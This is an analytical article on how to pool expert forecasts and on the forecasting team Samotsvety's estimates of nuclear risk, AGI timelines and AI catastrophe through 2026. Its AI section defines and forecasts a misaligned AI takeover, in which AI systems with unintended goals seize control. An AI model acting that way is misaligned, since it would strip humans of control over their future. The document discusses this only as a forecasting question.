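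Eric Neyman, who studies the theory of pooling, linked the choice of averaging rule to the choice of score. The log score penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so it treats 1% and 0.01% as very different. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%. Compared with picking one of them at random, using their geometric mean of odds, 25%, improves the expected log score by 0.11 whether or not the event happens, which is the largest improvement any forecast can guarantee. For the Brier score, the ordinary mean, 30%, gives the largest guaranteed improvement. Neyman suggested that the geometric mean of odds suits people who care about the difference between 1% and 0.01%. He didn't conclude that people should always match the rule to the score, since the geometric mean of odds had performed best on both scores in the Metaculus data.

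### The case for averaging probabilities

Alex Mennen argued the opposite in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to only 97.5%. The ordinary mean gives each event a third. One commenter proposed scaling the answers up to 100%, but Mennen replied that the probability of the first event would then rise merely because someone had asked about the other two.

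Mennen also thought external Bayesianity was a bad property for a rule that treats experts equally. If one expert expected the new evidence and another did not, the first has earned more trust and should get more weight afterwards.

Mennen thought the geometric mean of odds had done better in the tests because the forecasters were too cautious. It gives more extreme answers than the ordinary mean, which would help any group with that fault. Sevilla tested this explanation on Metaculus data by extremizing each average by whatever amount gave it the best score. In a later run on 899 questions, this reduced the gap between their Brier scores from 0.006 to 0.001. Mennen therefore seems mostly right about why the geometric mean did better, although it stayed slightly ahead.

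Philosophers have found a similar split. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who start with the same beliefs about a coin and then watch different tosses. If they geometrically pool their probabilities for each possible bias of the coin, they reach the beliefs that half of their combined evidence would have given them. But if they have seen equally many tosses, their pooled probability of heads on the next toss is also the arithmetic mean of their two probabilities, for a wide range of starting beliefs.

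For example, suppose two forecasters watch separate tosses of the same coin, and both begin by treating every bias as equally likely. One sees no heads in 98 tosses and puts the chance of heads next time at 1%. The other sees 18 heads in 98 and says 19%. Someone who had seen all 196 tosses would say 9.6%. The ordinary mean of the two forecasts is 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 4.6%. The geometric mean of odds can therefore be badly wrong even when everyone reasons perfectly. The comparison with nuclear forecasting is loose, because nuclear forecasters mostly read the same news rather than watching separate samples.

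The philosopher Toby Ord objected that decisions depend on expected value, which is proportional to probability. For example, someone might have to choose between a certain prize worth 10 and a gamble that pays 500 if an event happens. One expert gives the event a 10% chance and another 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 using the ordinary mean of these probabilities, and about 5 using the geometric mean of odds. Ord would take the gamble, since there is a fair chance that the first expert is right. If the second expert's figure were low enough, the geometric mean would put the gamble's value below 10 even if its prize were a thousand times larger.

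The reader who multiplied the March estimate by 7.75 to allow for small chances of a tenfold or hundredfold error was making the same kind of argument. In October, the choice of method would have greatly affected the team's advice. For someone with fifty years to live, a 50% chance of failing to leave London in time (Sempere's default) and the 78% chance of dying in a strike estimated in March, the multiplied steps imply an expected loss of about 33 hours. The trimmed direct answers imply 112 hours, and their ordinary mean implies 346, or about two weeks. Moving out for a month or more is probably not worth it to avoid losing 33 hours, but it might be to avoid losing two weeks.

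One commenter replied to Ord that well-chosen forecasters would almost never disagree so wildly, but among Samotsvety's forecasters, A's direct answer for London was a million times D's.

The ordinary mean can also give absurd results. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in a hundred million and a tenth person says one in ten, the mean is about one in a hundred, which would make buying tickets seem like an excellent investment. Ord accepted that no single rule works everywhere. If two experts put an institution's yearly risk of collapse at 10% and 0.1%, the ordinary mean of 5.05% implies that it will last about 20 years, but averaging the experts' expected lifespans gives 505 years.

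### Sevilla's exceptions and later practice

Sevilla kept the geometric mean of odds as the default but listed exceptions. He recommended the ordinary mean for models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions, since at most one of them can be right. He thought Ord's examples worked because they implicitly treated the experts as models of this kind, whereas real forecasters have usually already considered each other's arguments. Sevilla first counted Mennen's example of three events against his rule, but later changed his mind, arguing that adding up outcomes is not a natural operation in Bayesian reasoning.

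He advised excluding badly calibrated outliers if possible and otherwise using a robust method, such as the median. D is a plausible candidate for exclusion, since one chance in a hundred million per month implies a strike on London about once in eight million years. Dropping only D and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds gives 0.10%, the same as the median. Samotsvety's trimming also removes A, at the other extreme, which lowers the result to 0.066%. But discarding outliers can also remove good forecasts. One team member recalled giving a 10–20% chance to a tied national election when the crowd's estimate was near zero, and being right.

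Sevilla later came to favor extremizing by default, using a result by Neyman and Tim Roughgarden that suggests a power of about 1.73 for large groups. Applied to the seven forecasts of Russian use within a month, this would turn 4.0% into 0.4%. The simple version assumes that forecasters start from 50% and move away from it as they learn more, which poorly describes how people think about nuclear war. Sevilla got better results on Metaculus by measuring the movement from the share of past questions that had resolved "yes", but there is no such record for nuclear war.

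Newer methods are designed to get more information from how the forecasts are spread. Researchers at the University of York, working with Tetlock and Satopää, created a "skew-adjusted extremized mean" to detect small groups of especially well-informed forecasters. Metaculus uses the median when it combines forecasters into teams to compare people with AI systems. None of this work settles how to pool forecasts as small and scattered as those for London.

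Sempere now runs Sentinel, a group that watches the news for early signs of global catastrophes and publishes weekly forecasts. Samotsvety made its October 2024 forecasts of calamities partly to guide Sentinel's work, and still used the geometric mean of odds for some of them. It is less clear how Sentinel combines its own forecasters' estimates. In April 2026, *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* (Sempere, 2026) gave each pooled forecast with its range, such as a 14% chance (5% to 25%) that a cyberattack would cause more than $15 billion of damage within a year. The forecasters also estimated the amount of damage that had only a 5% chance of being exceeded. Their pooled estimate was $78 billion and the median was $100 billion, so Sentinel was not simply taking the median on that question, at least.

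## September 2022 to December 2026: the forecasts of AGI and AI catastrophe

Samotsvety published its first forecasts about AI in September 2022, shortly before the nuclear update. Lifland had mentioned in a book review that his teammates were more worried about AI than he had expected. They had discussed *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, and almost all of them gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070. A reader asked for the numbers. The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, separately asked the team three questions about AGI. Lifland put all the questions into one survey, and eleven members answered.

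### The September 2022 survey

Samotsvety published these pooled answers, with the highest and lowest forecasts for each question. The last column covers only the five members who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before they joined.

| Question | All eleven | Range | The five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS-AI | 25% | 3–91.5% | 14% |
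| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 45–99.5% | 86% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI is developed by 2070 | 38% | 4–98% | 23% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10–70% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45–80% | 77% |

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems whose goals differ from what their makers intended take control. APS-AI is Carlsmith's term for AI with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The FTX Foundation defined AGI roughly as AI that transforms the world as much as cheap systems able to replace human labour completely would.

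The 38% assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, so it is not an estimate of the overall risk. The team put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 73%, and the chance of AGI by 2070 can't be higher, so the chance of AGI by 2070 followed by catastrophe is at most 0.73 × 0.38, or 28%. The 38% covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects), whenever it happens and whether or not the AI takes over.

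Lifland trimmed the highest and lowest forecasts, as the team did for nuclear risk, but here it made little difference. Restoring those two forecasts, which are the ends of the range, raises the 25% to 27% and the 38% to 42%. Nobody gave an answer like one in a hundred million, so no single forecast could change the result much.

Lifland calculated separate figures for the five because effective altruists had worried about AI for years, and readers might suspect that members had formed their views before joining. Most of the five had barely engaged with effective altruism before they joined. Their probability of an AI takeover was little more than half the whole team's, but they thought AGI by 2100 was slightly more likely. The two groups therefore differed mostly on how dangerous AI would be, and much less on when AGI would arrive.

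If Lifland trimmed the five forecasts in the same way, their 14% reflects the views of only three people. If trimming made little difference to that figure, the other six must have averaged about 40%. The five also weren't a fully independent check, since several had become more involved in effective altruism after joining.

### Preparation and missing reasons

Most of the forecasters had at least read Carlsmith's report, and those short of time had skimmed it or watched a presentation. About five had some expertise in AI. Lifland, for example, had researched how to make AI systems robust to attack while an undergraduate, then worked at Ought, a non-profit research lab applying AI to reasoning.

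Members prepared more than most people do for such a survey, but the report they read together argues for taking the risk seriously and may have pulled them towards its conclusion. The report also gives little basis for a precise number. Carlsmith wrote in a footnote that his own central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

Lifland published the forecasts without reasons because the members had no time to write them. This is a serious gap because the answers range from 3% to 91.5%. The forecasters might disagree about whether powerful AI is coming, whether anyone can control it, or what counts as a takeover, and a reader can't tell which. In the book review, Lifland explained his own figure of 35% for a takeover by 2100 and said he could end up anywhere between 10% and 90% after more thought.

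He also ranked the forecasts of AI risk that he would defer to:

1. Individuals with great judgment who had spent a great deal of time on the question, such as Carlsmith and the researcher Ajeya Cotra
2. Samotsvety's pooled forecasts
3. Pooled forecasts from superforecasters
4. AI experts with great judgment who had not spent much time forecasting the risk

Lifland gave little weight to anything else. He guessed that fewer than a fifth of the people forecasting AI on Metaculus had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. He thought most AI researchers had incoherent views on the subject because they didn't see forecasting it as their job. He admitted he was biased in ranking his team above the superforecasters, and he was least sure where to rank the AI experts. The ranking favors people who have spent more time on AI risk, which is reasonable, but this also favors people who find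 the subject convincing, since others rarely spend years on it.

### The January 2023 update

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked for new forecasts for a review it was preparing, and the team met on 21 January 2023. Some later summaries misdate these forecasts to January 2026. This time AGI meant a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a human who answers knowledge questions better than 95% of people and can consult experts. In an adversarial test, the judges try hard to unmask the AI, and the humans try hard to prove that they are human. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the humans.

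The team knew this was an awkward definition, since judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it had become extremely capable and valuable. It asked forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition. Samotsvety published all eight forecasts:

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2028 | 2034 | never |
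| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2025 | 2035 | never |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |
| Mean | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |

The choice of pooling rule changed the London forecast tenfold, but it makes little difference here because the individual forecasts are close together. For AGI by 2030, the ordinary mean is 30.5% (published as 31%) and the geometric mean of odds is 30.0%.

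The team described its September figures as "a bit lower" than the new ones, which understates the change. A straight line between the new means for 2030 and 2050 gives about 50% by 2042, compared with 32% in September for roughly the same date. The team said that its members had since had more time to think and had used the latest AI systems. OpenAI had also released ChatGPT between the two forecasts. Some members still gave weight to Laplace's rule and similar methods, which start from how long people have tried and failed to build AGI. But the group now relied more on thinking through AI progress year by year, including the chance of a war over Taiwan. It thought AGI by 2030 was roughly 20% more likely if China neither blockaded nor invaded the island.

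Part of the 18-point rise may come from the new definition. An AI that passed the Turing test but cost too much to replace many workers would meet only the January definition, while one that transformed the economy but that judges could still pick out would meet only the September definition. Without answers from the same people to both questions, there is no way to tell how much of the rise was a change of mind.

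### Two easy misreadings

The post lists a "95% CI" of 2024 to 2059 beside the median year of 2041. This interval describes how much the eight forecasters disagreed about the year by which AGI was 50% likely to arrive. The team calculated the standard deviation of their median years (about nine years) and went 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean. The forecasters were far less certain about when AGI would arrive, since on average they gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2026 and a 19% chance of no AGI by 2100.

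The same formula gives an interval for the 90% year that starts in 2008, fifteen years before the forecast.

The 90% year of 2164 is an average of only the six people who named a year. F1 and F6 had no such year because they put the chance of AGI ever arriving at between 80% and 90%, since some other catastrophe might prevent it. Leaving them out makes the group look more confident than it was. If "never" is counted as later than any date, the median of all eight answers is 2225.

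### Selection and shared views

The team warned that members who found AI important or interesting might have been more likely to take part. It added that nearly the same people had taken part in September. This overlap shows that the change since then did not come from different membership, but it doesn't rule out the bias, because the September group could have had it too.

The eight forecasts may also not be independent of one another. When a reader remarked on the wide ranges in September, Lifland replied that a narrow range on such a hard question would have made him worry about herding. The range was much narrower by January, when the highest odds for AGI by 2050 were less than four times the lowest. In September, the highest odds for AGI within 20 years had been 21 times the lowest. The members had met to discuss their predictions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same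 agreement among people who had never met.

80,000 Hours, a careers charity, reviewed expert forecasts in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The review raises the selection problem and a second objection, that skill at forecasting current events may not carry over to radically new ones decades away. Samotsvety had said much the same about its own record. The second objection is fair, but it applies equally to superforecasters who expected AGI much later, so it justifies wider uncertainty rather than a later date.

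### The persuasion tournament and Epoch's review

The best comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued in teams and wrote down their reasons. They stopped updating on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT. One question was whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI existed. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median answers:

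| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Tournament experts, all fields | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Tournament AI experts (five people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 (Turing test) | 31% | 63% | 81% |

The groups' forecasts for 2100 nearly agree. For 2030, Samotsvety's figure is thirty times the superforecasters', and the different definitions probably don't explain a gap that large. The outcome will also be much more informative than it was for London. It will favour Samotsvety's forecast by about thirty to one if AGI arrives by 2030, but the superforecasters' by only about 1.4 to one if it doesn't.

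Two other tournament results allow closer comparisons with Samotsvety's forecasts. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, using almost the same definition as the FTX Foundation. Samotsvety had given 32% by 2042. The tournament also asked when an AI would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and meet three other criteria, including one for coding and one for learning an old Atari game. The superforecasters' median was 2060, about two decades later than Samotsvety's 2041.

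The superforecasters' answers are not very consistent, though. They gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, but a 13% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070. Hadshar notes this and concludes that it is unclear how informative the forecasts are.

The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. This is far below Samotsvety's 25% for an AI takeover, but a takeover need not kill that many people, and the 25% assumes that no other catastrophe comes first. The tournament had more forecasters and rewarded accuracy, partly by scoring people on how well they predicted other forecasters' answers. This encouraged them to think hard, but also to stay close to the consensus. Samotsvety's members had probably spent longer on AI.

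In a review by Epoch AI, eight staff members divided their trust among five sources of judgment-based forecasts. Samotsvety received the largest average share, 40%, ahead of Metaculus with 23%, Cotra with 17%, Holden Karnofsky (a grantmaker who writes about AI) with 12% and a survey of AI researchers with 8%. Individual staff members gave Samotsvety between 24% and 55%. They explained that they knew the team's work and trusted its forecasting ability. Yagudin was among those who commented on the review, and the 40% reflects the team's reputation among people close to it rather than a test of its accuracy.

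The review also changed the numbers by fitting a smooth curve to each person's forecast and pooling the curves. This gave 28% by 2030, 60% by 2050 and 89% by 2100. The last figure is well above the 81% Samotsvety published. One likely reason is that this type of curve always rises towards 100%, which F1 and F6 had ruled out. 80,000 Hours later repeated the 28% figure but mistakenly attached Metaculus's four-part definition of AGI to it.

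### The forecasts in December 2026

Samotsvety seems not to have published another AGI forecast since January 2023. Its members on average gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2026. It is hard to settle whether any AI meets their definition, because Samotsvety set no time limit for the test and named nobody to decide whether an AI has met the definition in spirit. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI and guess which was which. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, people took it for the human 73% of the time. Samotsvety's test is much harder, because determined judges compare the AI with an unusually knowledgeable person who has experts to consult.

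Someone who held the team's 2023 views, and had learned only that 2026 ended without AGI, should lower the chance of AGI by 2030:

$$\frac{0.31-0.10}{1-0.10}\approx 0.23$$

But AI has also progressed faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. This counts against the tournament's 1% for 2030 more than against Samotsvety's 31%, though fast progress over 18 months doesn't show when AGI will arrive.

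Lifland has kept forecasting, now at the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. According to the Longterm Wiki, his median year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was about 2060 in 2021, 2050 in July 2022 and 2038 in January 2024. It had reached 2031 by April 2025. That month, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which Lifland co-wrote, described a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Lifland and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later.

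His median then moved back to 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 in January 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. Lifland still set his dates later than those from the group's model, to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data.

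The largest revision came on 10 November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given under a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

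Samotsvety's 2023 figures imply only about a 15% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, for a milestone that is probably easier. But the new forecast relies heavily on METR's report about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the report is evidence about automating AI research, not about the step from there to AI that beats experts in every field. That step may need data that AI companies can't collect quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the revision is in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

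These newer forecasts suggest that Samotsvety's 31% for 2030 was more likely too low than too high. They are weaker evidence about the 25% for a takeover. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher with human intentions, but the takeover forecast runs to 2100. A century that ends without a takeover would favour one member's estimate of 3% over another's 91.5% by about eleven to one.
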